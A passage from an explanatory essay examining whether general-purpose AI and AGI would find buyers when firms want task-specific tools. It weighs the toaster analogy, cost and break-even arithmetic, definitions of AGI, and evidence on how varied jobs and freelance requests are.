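# Whether general-purpose AI has a market when most buyers want special-purpose tools

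## General-purpose and special-purpose AI, and what counts as demand

Artificial intelligence (AI) products differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess program only plays chess, and a bank's fraud detector only flags suspicious card payments. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can draft a letter, explain a tax form, write software and translate Portuguese without being rebuilt for each task. Several AI companies want to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. An old commercial objection is that companies want a tool that does one job well and cheaply, not general intelligence. If the objection is right, general systems have no market, or at least not one that would pay for building them.

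Whether general-purpose AI has a market depends on which system is meant. Today's general models are already on sale, so there are records of what buyers spend on them. A system able to do most human work is a different product, and demand for it can only be predicted. Sales of today's models, good or poor, do not prove whether such a system would sell.

### Generality comes in degrees

A special-purpose tool is a system designed or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. One example is Stockfish, a free chess program that beats every human player. Researchers at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems by performance and breadth, and their table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints, lists Stockfish as narrow and in the top class for performance. A general-purpose system is a single AI system that people can use for many unrelated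 tasks without rebuilding it for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses nearly the same definition and includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its examples.

The line between general-purpose and special-purpose AI is blurry. The DeepMind table lists AlphaFold, a family of systems that predict the shapes of proteins, as narrow. The safety report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models like it to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Both classifications are reasonable. They use different standards for how many tasks a system must cover, how varied those tasks must be, and how much adaptation is allowed.

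The game-playing program AlphaGo plays only Go. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but all three are board games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and its developers trained a separate copy for each. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classifies it as narrow AI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) emphasizes that people typically need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its context or task changes even a little. He also thinks that unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources, and that people do not have it either. On that view, every real system falls somewhere between complete specialization and unlimited generality.

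*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it has a single speciality. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 because driving combines several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded, get a 3 for working across domains that require different abilities. A 4 would cover most human cognitive domains, and a 5 would cover all of them. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with DeepMind's, which grades performance finely but divides breadth only into narrow and general. Buyers care about both performance and breadth, but neither scheme measures the cost of refitting a system, which buyers have to pay.

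### What people mean by AGI

AGI belongs at the upper end of any such scale, but people disagree about where it starts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001.

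The best-known definition today is an economic one. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The charter dates from 2018. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reads the company's newer principles, of April 2026, as putting less weight on AGI, though the mission still names it.)

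*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this with ten equally weighted groups of abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision. It leaves economic value out of the definition because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. In October 2025 it gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 was on sale at the time, so an AI can evidently have customers while falling well short of AGI in this sense.

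Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties and comparing their results with those of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They add that such tests cannot replace workplace trials, which help predict economic effects.

Whether AGI has a market depends partly on how AGI is defined. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI can do work that somebody pays for, so there is necessarily some demand for it, though it may not be cheaper than the people who do that work. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, cites this clause as plain commercial logic. Any system that met the contract's definition would have a market. Only a cognitive definition leaves open whether anybody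 would want to buy AGI once it is built.

Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that the economic definition is relative to a time and a culture, because the work people value changes. Once machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work loses much of its value, and people mostly stop doing it and find something else to do for money. Nobody a thousand years ago could have pictured a rheumatologist or a management consultant. Similarly, a large language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery, would be of little use to an economy centered on milking and harvesting. Togelius also finds it preposterous that any technology would outperform people at whatever work they invent in response to it.

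The relativity is real, but specifying a date removes most of it, because "most of the work that people were paid for in 2026" is a fixed target. The stronger half of the objection seems less sound. The machines in Togelius's history could not take up the new occupations because they could not learn them. The dispute is about whether a system that learns new tasks as readily as a person would also be shut out, and the history of ploughs and looms cannot settle that. A machine also does not necessarily lose its buyers when the work it does becomes cheap. For example, very few people in rich countries still farm, but the remaining farms buy many tractors.

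Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a related criticism of OpenAI's definition. They argue that nobody can assess it, because any test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. They distinguish definitions that require a system to *do* tasks immediately from definitions that require it to *learn* them, and they prefer the latter because the speed of learning can be measured. A buyer would notice the difference too, because a system that has to learn the job first costs money before it earns any. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection to definitions based on performance: whoever claims to have reached AGI also picks the tasks that count, and a given buyer's task may not be among them.

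Some critics would drop the term "AGI". The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed was released in burning. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post by 4gravitons, replies that AGI may be hopeless as a scientific concept and still make sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, but people know what it means, and word processors changed what offices hire people to do. AGI would be the same kind of product, but able to do many more tasks. This seems the right way to use the term when discussing markets, as long as the definition doesn't assume that AGI will sell.

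### From a general model to one buyer's task

A general model starts with one very large round of training. Developers collect text, and often images and sound, and have the model predict parts of it, such as a missing word in a sentence. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. Over an enormous number of corrections, the model picks up grammar, facts and ways of solving problems that nobody programmed by hand.

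Once trained, a general-purpose model can be adapted to a particular job in two common ways. One is prompting, which means describing the task in ordinary words. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could do a passable job on many tasks this way, although its developers had neither trained it for many of them nor expected the ability. The other is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data from one task or field, such as a hospital's own reports. Some products also run the model as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps and uses software tools on its own.

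Bommasani and colleagues introduced the name "foundation model" for such systems. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it obscures how unfinished the systems are and how much adaptation they need. That adaptation makes it hard to classify sales as either general-purpose or special-purpose. For example, an application company (a firm that sells a product for one trade or task) might adapt another firm's general model to read contracts and sell the result to lawyers. The lawyers have then bought a special-purpose tool, but the application company has bought the use of a general-purpose system. Whether this counts as demand for general-purpose AI depends on whether "demand" refers to the lawyers or the application company.

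### What it costs and what a buyer would give

Fixed cost is the cost of creating a system, however often it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose system built from scratch. Running cost is the cost of each additional use, mainly for computation. It has become more important lately because, according to the same report, improvements increasingly come from extra computation at the time of use, as when a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Adaptation cost is the cost of fitting the system to one buyer's task, which can mean writing and testing prompts, gathering examples for fine-tuning, or connecting the model to the buyer's records.

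Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product rather than go without it. An insurer that spends $10,000 a month on sorting letters by hand might pay nearly that much for a system that sorted them equally well, less the cost of adapting the system and checking its output. If a rival then offers a letter-sorting tool for $1,000, the insurer's willingness to pay doesn't change, because going without would still cost it $10,000. But no seller of a general system will get much more than $1,000 for that job, so the price can be far below what the system is worth to the insurer.

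For the seller the arithmetic is simple. If customers use the system *n* times, at a price *p* and a running cost *c* per use, sales cover a fixed cost *F* only when

*n* × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *F*.

A model that cost $500 million to create and earns two cents per use above its running cost needs 25 billion uses to break even. If competition pushes the price down to the running cost, it can't break even, however much it is used.

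### Four claims about demand

People who argue over whether AGI has a market often run together four claims that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that buyers want generality for its own sake. Hardly any company does, and this is not peculiar to AI. Most business purchases are derived demand, meaning that companies want a thing because of what it helps them produce. A haulage firm buys lorries because it wants to make deliveries. The closest a buyer comes to paying for breadth itself is paying for option value, which is the value of being able to do something later that the buyer cannot yet name. It may well be true that no purchasing manager ever asked for general intelligence, but that refutes only this claim.

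A separate claim is that buyers will pay for a general system because it does their specific tasks. A company could be indifferent to generality and still choose the general system if it handled the company's invoices and customer letters at an acceptable price. The choice would then depend on how the system compares with special-purpose tools on each task, in quality, price, adaptation cost and the effort of checking the work. Most of the real disagreement is about this comparison.

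Another claim is that selling the system covers its cost. Having many paying customers does not prove this, because the result depends on the margin over running cost and on how large the fixed cost has grown by the time the next model is due. A general model could be useful and popular and still lose money.

Finally, some people hold that someone will build AGI whether or not it sells. This claim concerns funding and motive rather than customer demand. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that the company buys huge amounts of computing power "while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in a future of universal prosperity. The AI Now Institute argues instead that the promise of imminent AGI is a sales pitch to investors that keeps money flowing into data centres. In both accounts, the spending comes before the customers. Governments can also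 provide the money. AI Now recounts that in the 1980s the United States put a billion dollars of public money into a Strategic Computing Initiative with similarly broad aims, and that it failed even on its own terms.

AGI could be built even if companies prefer special-purpose tools, and building it would not show that anyone had wanted to buy it. But demand still affects whether it gets built, because private investors who fund a system before it has customers are mostly betting that customers will come. If that bet plainly failed, the work would need funding from a government or a very patient donor to continue.

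## The argument that companies want tools, and the toaster comparison

People who doubt that AGI will sell sometimes argue that companies want tools for specific tasks, just as someone who wants toast buys a toaster rather than a robot chef that can also make toast. By this reasoning, a company that wants its invoices sorted will buy an invoice sorter.

The fullest version of the comparison comes from Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who also trains neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to write humour. In *The AI revolution will be led by toasters, not droids*, Shane (2018) argues that future AI will look more like a cupboard full of gadgets than a science-fiction robot. The online magazine Aeon first published the essay, and the *European Business Review* reprinted it on 20 July 2018.

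Nobody has a clear claim to have invented the comparison. *Automated intelligence is not AI*, a post on the blog *world spirit sock puppet*, also uses a toaster, but to explain when a rigid tool is worth its up-front cost. Doubts about generality are older than Shane's essay. On 14 May 1997, days after a computer beat the world chess champion, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the winner was a specialized system. In *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, Hanson (1997) was sure that software as general as people would one day be possible, but wondered how long the costs of generality would delay it, since even people cannot use much of the generality they have.

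### The wonder-box and the toaster

Shane's essay is based on two runs of the same basic learning program. In one run, the network was trained on some 30,000 recipes for all kinds of dishes, including soups and barbecues, before it wrote its own. Its recipe for "Spread Chicken Rice" calls for two pounds of seeded hearts and a cup of "shredded fresh mint or raspberry pie", and the dish bakes "for 2 to 1 hour". In the other run, the network was trained only on cake recipes. It produced a much better recipe, for a carrot cake with sensible amounts of flour and cinnamon and a believable baking time. The recipe still has no carrots in it, and Shane notes that anyone who followed the instructions closely would get a single baked egg yolk.

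Shane calls the all-recipes network a wonder-box and the cake network a toaster. She attributes the difference to capacity, since a network of a given size can only keep track of so much. The cake network didn't need to learn when to use chocolate rather than potatoes, or when to bake rather than simmer. She reports the same pattern in a program that draws pictures from captions. It drew a fairly good yellow bird after training only on birds, but struggled to draw a girl eating pizza when its task covered everything from stop signs to cows.

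Shane concludes from this that any algorithm that tries to generalise gets worse at each of its tasks, and that developers often do better to build toasters. Her commercial examples fit this conclusion. Companies were already using chatbots that handled simple questions about phone bills, and programs that predicted why a customer was calling and showed the prediction to the person answering. Facebook had just retired M, an assistant that was supposed to book hotels and theatre tickets and arrange visits from a parrot.

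The essay prints one recipe from each network and gives no scores, so the recipe experiment is a demonstration rather than a measurement. A bigger problem for applying it to a market is that it varies the breadth of the network but keeps the kind of network the same, whereas the seller of a general system can make it thousands of times larger and train it on vastly more text.

Shane's later experiments show how much this matters. In *Recipe reviews*, on her blog AI Weirdness, she recalls that her earliest recipe networks had to learn everything from scratch, including spelling and punctuation, and produced terrible recipes. GPT-3 was trained on recipes along with a large part of the rest of the internet, and its recipes were "boringly plausible". Following its Black Forest cake recipe would probably produce a cake. For AI Weirdness' *Botober 2025* (2025), she went back to a tiny network and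 trained it solely on about 800 recipes for jello, the American gelatine dessert. The results, which included a "One Banana Salad" with no bananas, made less sense than those she had got five years earlier from GPT-2, a broadly trained predecessor of GPT-3.

These findings are compatible. If two networks are the same size and are trained from scratch, the one with the narrower job has an advantage. But a network that has already learned a lot about language in general can apply that knowledge to recipes. Shane's 2018 essay describes a small version of this effect, called transfer learning. A program trained to identify animals can already detect edges and textures, so it needs little retraining to identify fruit, though she adds that it can then no longer identify animals. The essay's general rule that breadth always makes an algorithm worse is therefore false as stated. It holds when capacity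 is the main limit on performance, and capacity was much more limiting in 2018.

Shane still expects small applications to do best. In the Scientific American interview *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she gives the example of voicemail transcription, where a few mistakes do no harm because the user can always listen to the message. She also praises the tailor-made AI techniques that drug researchers use to find promising candidates for laboratory testing. Her argument used to be that general systems were incompetent, but now it is that their training rewards text that sounds correct whether or not it is. This objection is about reliability, so it could apply even to a broad system that writes excellent recipes.

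### The argument in six steps

Advocates of the argument rarely write it out in full. Put together from their various statements, it goes like this:

1. Buyers have specific tasks that they want done.
2. A special-purpose tool does a specific task at lower cost than a general-purpose system.
3. The special-purpose tool also does the task better.
4. The special-purpose tool is easier to test, and its seller can more easily answer for what it does.
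5. So general-purpose systems will find few buyers.
6. So firms will have little reason to build AGI.

Steps 1 to 4 are the premises, and the argument can hold even if some of them are weakened. Buyers could still choose a tool that is slightly worse than a general system if it were far cheaper. But the argument fails unless somebody has already built the right tool, or would build it for a price the buyer could accept, and its advocates usually leave this condition unstated.

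Venture capitalist Phin Barnes states premise 1 most plainly in *The Real Value of AI Isn’t General Intelligence* (2024). He observes that a manufacturer doesn't need its AI to write poetry while controlling robot arms, and that a pharmaceutical firm doesn't need its drug-discovery model to handle customer service. Both observations are true, but they show only that the manufacturer won't pay extra for the poetry. They give it no reason to refuse a system that controls the arms well and can also write poetry. The pharmaceutical firm presumably does need something to handle customer service, so its combined needs are much broader than any one of them.

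Most advocates rely mainly on premise 2. Barnes expects AGI to use more power than narrower models unless there is a more efficient design, and asks what happens if it needs 100 times more memory or responds with a noticeable delay. Air Street Press' *Alchemy doesn't scale*, an essay from a venture investor in AI companies, compares a powerful general model to a Ferrari in a crowded city, where the owner pays for speed they can't use. It adds that few office workers need a $7,000 Mac Pro to run a browser and a music service.

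IBM's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, makes the same complaint about efficiency. He told Rubio-Licht, in *AGI might have an efficiency problem* for the newsletter The Deep View, that he doesn't need AGI to write an email. He said the human brain runs on 20 watts, while a single board of Nvidia chips draws 1,200 watts and an AI system needs tens or hundreds of these boards. The system therefore draws about a thousand times as much power as the brain.

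The figures don't support premise 2 as well as they seem to. They compare a machine with a person, while premise 2 compares a general machine with a specialised one, and both of those run on chips. The figures also measure power rather than energy per task. If a person takes ten minutes to write an email, their brain uses 12,000 joules, which one of those boards uses in ten seconds. The board uses more energy per email only if it writes fewer than one in those ten seconds, and a data centre serves many customers at once.

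The newsletter Top Carbon Chauvinist gives the boldest version of premise 2. It proposes as a rule that for every task an AGI performs, at least one non-AGI does it just as well, more cheaply and more reliably. This also covers premise 4 and most of premise 3. The rule is quite plausible if "at least one" includes tools that somebody *could* build, because a designer who knows the task in advance can leave out everything the task doesn't require. But a buyer who has to answer a letter this afternoon can't use a tool that hasn't been built. If the phrase includes only tools already on sale, the rule fails for any task too rare or too new for anyone to have built a tool for it. The newsletter offers the rule as a bet, without evidence for either reading.

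The best evidence for premise 3 in these statements is Shane's experiment, with the limits already described. Air Street Press adds an example from the war in Ukraine. Custom drones from American start-ups carried advanced communications and anti-jamming equipment, which made them conspicuous to Russian electronic warfare units, while cheap off-the-shelf Chinese drones blended into the background noise. This is a good example of overpriced technology, but it seems to count against premise 3, because the custom drones were the specialised product and the drones that did better were mass-market machines that soldiers had put to a new use.

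Air Street Press is more persuasive about medicine, where its point really belongs to premise 4. It accepts that GPT-4 did better on medical test questions than some models fine-tuned for medicine. It replies that an examination is only a proxy for a doctor's work, and that even a very powerful general model would be unlikely to get regulatory approval for clinical use without the detailed human evaluation and adversarial testing that Google gave its medical model, Med-PaLM. (Med-PaLM is itself a general language model with further training in medicine.)

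*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four reasons. It was written when a model with a billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) was state of the art. The first reason, which supports premise 2, is that most companies that use machine learning use simple models, because no competent data scientist picks a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. The second, which supports premise 4, is that developers can write tests far more easily for a system with a few tasks than for one that is supposed to do anything. The other two, diminishing returns and opportunity cost, bear directly on step 6 and don't depend on what customers want.

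The people who make this argument professionally have a financial interest in it. Barnes writes for founders and invests in the kind of company he recommends founding. Air Street Press belongs to an investor that also depends on start-ups, most of which could never afford to train a leading general model. IBM sells smaller models to large companies, and Puri told Rubio-Licht that IBM favours small and medium-sized models built for the task. Companies that sell general models have just as much interest in the opposite conclusion. These investors and suppliers may still be right, since they see a lot of customers, but their confidence is weak evidence, and the points they concede deserve more attention than their general claims.

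Two of those concessions imply that special-purpose products depend on general ones, as the lawyers' contract reader depends on another firm's model. Barnes expects the best founders to build "scaffolding around large models" for specific needs, and expects the makers of those models to compete on how easily others can use them. Puri grants that work on general intelligence advances the underlying technology and that purpose-built models benefit. Step 5 could therefore be true of retail buyers but false of the market as a whole.

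### From few buyers to no AGI

Step 6 is a much stronger claim than step 5 and doesn't follow from it alone. A developer cares about the margin its customers bring in rather than how many there are, and a hundred customers who each pay $10 million above running cost contribute a billion dollars. The argument would also need a premise that none of the few buyers would pay very much, but premises 1 to 4 don't rule out a small number of buyers with very valuable problems.

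The argument would also need to cover every developer, since it only takes one to build AGI. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do EA folks think that a path to zero AGI development is …* notes that most of the field isn't developing AGI, and that a few groups pushing for general capability may drive progress at the top. If so, the many firms that sensibly stick to narrow tools have no bearing on whether those few succeed. The same contributor mentions Comprehensive AI Services, a proposed future in which people solve as many problems as possible with AI while avoiding generality. The whole industry would have to do something like this for step 6 to come true.

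A developer might not want to sell AGI at all. It could keep a system able to do most intellectual work and use it to run its own research or to compete in other industries. The developer's return would then come from what it sold in those industries, and wouldn't depend on whether other companies wanted to buy a general-purpose system.

Companies can also raise money before they have any customers, as in OpenAI's own account of its spending. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable, but it also describes investors, entrepreneurs and governments putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025. Step 6 is a claim about what firms have reason to do, and a firm that can raise money to build AGI has a reason to build it while the money lasts, even if everyone funding it is mistaken about the eventual market.

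The two remaining reasons given for step 6 in the forum post don't depend on customers. One is that larger models bring diminishing returns. Developers have found that a model's error tends to fall with its size according to a power law, which means that each doubling removes a constant *fraction* of the remaining avoidable error. Suppose that fraction is 5 per cent and a model starts with 100 avoidable errors in every thousand answers. The first doubling removes five of them. The tenth removes about three, although it adds 512 times as many parameters as the first did.

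That is a real obstacle, but it concerns errors rather than money, and the post concedes that a small gain in accuracy can bring a large gain in profit. In its example, the best search engine might be 100 times as profitable as the second best, so going from 97 to 98 per cent could be worth far more than going from 96 to 97. Going from 97 to 98 per cent also removes a third of the remaining failures. For a buyer who has to pay somebody to deal with each failure, the last few percentage points may decide whether the system is worth having.

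The other reason is opportunity cost, what a firm gives up by choosing one project over another. The post suggests that people have a comparative advantage in activities like planning, and technology in activities like large-scale image processing, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them. This is obviously good advice for most firms, but a few could still specialise in AGI and sell it to the rest, as a few firms do with jet engines.

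The World of Weird Things blog post *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i.?* makes a more basic complaint about the return on investment. It asks what AGI is for, as a software architect would before starting any project. Developers of an expert system (a program that applies specialist knowledge to one field) can measure the return in lives saved or efficiency gained. The post argues that AGI's benefits are nebulous and that its developers may not even be able to tell when they have finished. This counts against investing in AGI when the goal is a humanlike mind for its own sake. It has much less force against a goal like OpenAI's, which uses economically valuable work as the test, because developers can then measure progress by the tasks that customers already pay people to do.

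The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, known for his warnings about advanced AI, reaches a conclusion similar to step 6 by considering public benefit. He believes that domain-expert systems could provide most conceivable benefits without AGI. He calls a system domain-specific if it must be redesigned to work in another domain. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, cannot learn to sort mail from demonstrations, whereas an average person can learn to cook, drive or look after children. Yampolskiy may be right that the world could do without AGI, but it could still have a market, since companies regularly buy things that society could do without. The toaster comparison also tends to hide a cost of special-purpose systems, because by his definition somebody has to pay for a redesign for each new domain.

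### When buying AI is like buying a toaster

A toaster is a good purchase because making toast is a fixed, physical task that the manufacturer knows before designing the machine, and because people make so much toast that the design cost per slice is negligible. The comparison supports the argument about AI only to the extent that what companies want from AI shares these features.

*Automated intelligence is not AI* explains why the features matter. Before toasters, somebody held bread near a fire, watched it, judged how done it was, and moved it. A toaster removes the need for that judgment by holding the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right length of time. Similarly, a rabbit-shaped mould lets people make chocolate rabbits without knowing what a rabbit looks like. More generally, the post argues that people can deal with a problem either by using flexible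 intelligence on the spot or by owning an inflexible device that is just right for it. They start with flexible intelligence because it is useful for many things, so they usually have some available. If the problem keeps coming up, the device becomes worth buying.

Whether a special-purpose tool saves money depends heavily on how often it is used. Suppose one costs $50,000 to create and saves 20 cents per use compared with a general system. It pays for itself after 250,000 uses. A bank that checks a million card payments a day would reach that number in six hours. A manufacturer that reviews 300 supplier contracts a year would need more than 800 years. Even if the tool saved $20 per contract, the manufacturer would need more than eight years, and its contracts would probably have changed by then. A software firm can recover the cost sooner by selling one tool to many manufacturers, if their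 contracts are similar enough for the same tool to work.

The table gives rough judgments of how well some common AI purchases match a toaster on three of the features.

| Purchase | Is the task fixed? | Does the developer know it in advance? | Does one buyer repeat it in huge numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging suspicious card payments | Mostly, though fraudsters change their methods | Yes | Yes |
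| Transcribing voicemail | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a phone company |
| Answering questions about phone bills | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Reviewing contracts | Partly | In outline | Seldom |
| Writing software | No | In outline | Many tasks, few of them alike |
| Helping office staff with whatever comes up | No | No | Many tasks, few of them alike |

The toaster comparison works well for the purchases at the top and badly for those at the bottom. The companies in Shane's essay were buying mostly from the top, perhaps because nothing at the bottom worked yet. Facebook's M was an attempt at the bottom row. Its failure was good evidence about M's technology, but it didn't show that people had no interest in having a hotel booked for them.

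Toasters and AI models differ most in their physical limits. Shane observes that a toaster-sized appliance that also steamed rice and made ice cream would have to give up a bread slot, and would probably do nothing well. An appliance has to fit on the counter, and the manufacturer has to put the extra metal into every unit it sells. Software has no such limit on size, and a developer can copy a finished model almost for free. The buyer of a general model may pay for extra computation, because a larger model generally does more arithmetic for every word it produces, but engineers can reduce that cost. Skills in a model can also improve one another, as Shane's animal and fruit example shows, whereas adding a bread slot to a rice steamer doesn't improve the rice.

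Kitchens are less specialised than the comparison suggests. They usually also have a stove, an oven and a good knife, each of which does many jobs. People buy a toaster because they make toast most mornings. If they wanted a toasted sandwich twice a year, they would use a frying pan. Shane also compares the future of AI to a smartphone full of apps. This is more apt than her cupboard of gadgets, but it supports the opposing view as much as hers, because the apps all run on one general-purpose machine.

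Someone also has to design special-purpose tools such as the toaster. In the comments on *Automated intelligence is not AI*, one reader points out that a chocolate-rabbit mould saves labour only because a person did the thinking needed to design it. The reader then imagines a machine that would produce the mould on request, starting from a library of information about rabbits, chocolate-making and Easter, and considers it "pretty darn general". Companies can already do something similar by having a general model write a small program, which they can then run a million times at almost no cost per use. A company that does this gets the cheap, narrow tool that companies are said to want by paying for a general-purpose system to make it.

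## How narrow the work is that buyers want done

Nearly every company wants specific tasks done, so the argument's first premise is true. But companies mostly buy things for what those things help them produce, so a company that wants only specific results may still buy a general system to get them.

A company will pay roughly the sum of what a general-purpose system saves it on each task. Suppose a small firm has 40 minor chores, such as chasing late payments and checking translated labels, and each costs it $500 a year in staff time. No single chore justifies a $3,000 piece of software. But a system that did all 40 acceptably would be worth up to $20,000 a year, even though the owner wanted only those 40 specific things done. Premise 1 therefore counts against general systems only if the specific tasks are also few, fixed and easy to describe beforehand.

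### Why firms hire people for narrow jobs

Employment is the strongest counterexample to the idea that narrow work calls for a worker who can do only that work. Everyone a firm hires is generally intelligent. A hotel that needs a night receptionist hires someone who could also learn bookkeeping or raise a child, but it pays the going rate for night receptionists and nothing extra for those other abilities.

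A hotel's night receptionist spends most of the shift handing out key cards, which a machine could do. But the receptionist also deals with a burst pipe above room 12, or a guest whose booking is for the wrong month. When the hotel changes its booking software, the receptionist learns the new screens in an afternoon. The manager can leave a note saying to be nice to the wedding party but to stop giving away breakfasts, without defining "nice". Before going home, the receptionist tells the cleaners which rooms to skip. The hotel didn't set out to buy breadth, but it uses the receptionist's breadth for odd cases, changing duties, instructions in ordinary language and coordination with other staff.

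One objection is that firms can't hire a person who has only one skill, so the fact that all employees are generally intelligent doesn't reveal what firms would prefer. Firms also have to fill each employee's working day, which gives them a reason to combine several tasks into one job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice as a trade-off between the skill that a broad job demands and the coordination that narrow jobs require. Splitting work among more people creates more hand-offs, and a paid worker waits during each one. When AI does a task and a person only checks it, that person needs less skill, so their waiting time costs the firm less in wages. The firm then has less reason to keep the tasks together. In this model, AI can make jobs narrower, which would presumably make it easier to buy a separate tool for each piece of the work.

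The objection is partly right. Hiring doesn't prove that a hotel would turn down a cheaper, narrower receptionist if one existed. But firms have long had narrow machines and used them to replace lift attendants and telephone operators, whose work was unusually fixed. The jobs that people still do are disproportionately those where the available machines weren't good enough. Some of these jobs require manual skill or friendliness more than broad mental ability, so we can't tell from the counterexample how much breadth employers use.

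### How varied jobs are

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) used a language model to extract the tasks from 283,484 British Civil Service vacancies. The average vacancy had 9.6 tasks and the median had eight. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 13 tasks for economists, but the 2,818 Civil Service vacancies for economists contained 24,048 unique tasks.

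That last figure probably overstates the variety. It amounts to about 8.5 unique tasks per vacancy, nearly as many as the average vacancy contains, so many must describe similar work in different words. The model also divided jobs more finely than a person would. In a sample of 200 job descriptions, it found an average of 12 tasks per description, while a human reviewer found eight.

Their more useful result is about how tasks vary within a job. Eight AI models estimated how much of each task current AI systems could perform. Differences between tasks in the same role accounted for 65.3 per cent of the variation in these scores, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0 per cent. The scores are estimates rather than trial results, and random errors in them would inflate the 65.3 per cent figure somewhat. Still, a typical civil servant seems to have some tasks that suit AI and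 others that don't, and a department can't tell which from the job title.

A mixed job could suit either kind of product. A special-purpose tool might take over the one task it does well and leave the rest to a person, but whether this works depends on how easily that task can be separated from the others. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarises the relevant economic theory. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that firms must balance the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating specialists. More recent work by Luis Garicano and others distinguishes between weak bundles of tasks, where AI can remove one task, and strong bundles, which stay intact because the tasks depend on each other. A company with ten narrow tools also has to coordinate them, since a person or another system must carry information between them.

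Chin and colleagues also studied what clients ask for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. This is closer to a purchase than a job advert is, because the client can ask for exactly one piece of work. They sorted the requests into more than 400 standard tasks. Ordinary postings combined 3.19 distinct tasks on average, and postings that involved AI combined 3.35. A client might want AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics together, because only the combination gives a finished product. (These counts aren't comparable with the Civil Service's, which come from a much finer division of the work.)

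Three tasks is a small number, and most of the combinations were familiar. Only 8.4 per cent of task pairs in AI-related postings were ones that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings. A software firm could anticipate most of these bundles and build a product for each. The freelance evidence supports a moderate version of premise 1, in which buyers want small packages of related work rather than single tasks or everything at once.

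People who already have a general system use it for a wider range of work. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding about work-related ChatGPT messages that involve tasks characteristic of a particular occupation. In 43.5 per cent of these messages, the occupation wasn't the user's own. For example, an accountant might ask for help with an advertisement, which a tool built for accountants wouldn't handle. But the figure measures use rather than willingness to pay, and people may try things with ChatGPT just because it's available. Half of the paper's six authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in the result.

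Evidence that jobs are getting broader is weaker. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job adverts, reports that adverts increasingly combine technical work with coordination, documentation and compliance. It also cautions that the phrases used for these duties are among the most formulaic in job adverts, so the wording may have changed even if the work has not.

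Work also looks less varied if one counts skills instead of tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that O*NET lists 18,796 task requirements in 923 occupations, but notes that many occupations share similar skills, such as writing. A good writing tool could therefore sell to people in hundreds of occupations, even if it were useless for most of the work in each one.

### The long tail of customer queries

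Answering a retailer's customer queries is more varied work than it sounds. Most customers ask where their parcel is or how to return something. The rest ask "long tail" questions, which are individually rare but numerous in total. For example, one customer has paid twice because the page froze, and answering properly means finding the fault in the page's code. Another wants to return a present without the giver finding out. A widow wants to close her husband's account but doesn't have his password.

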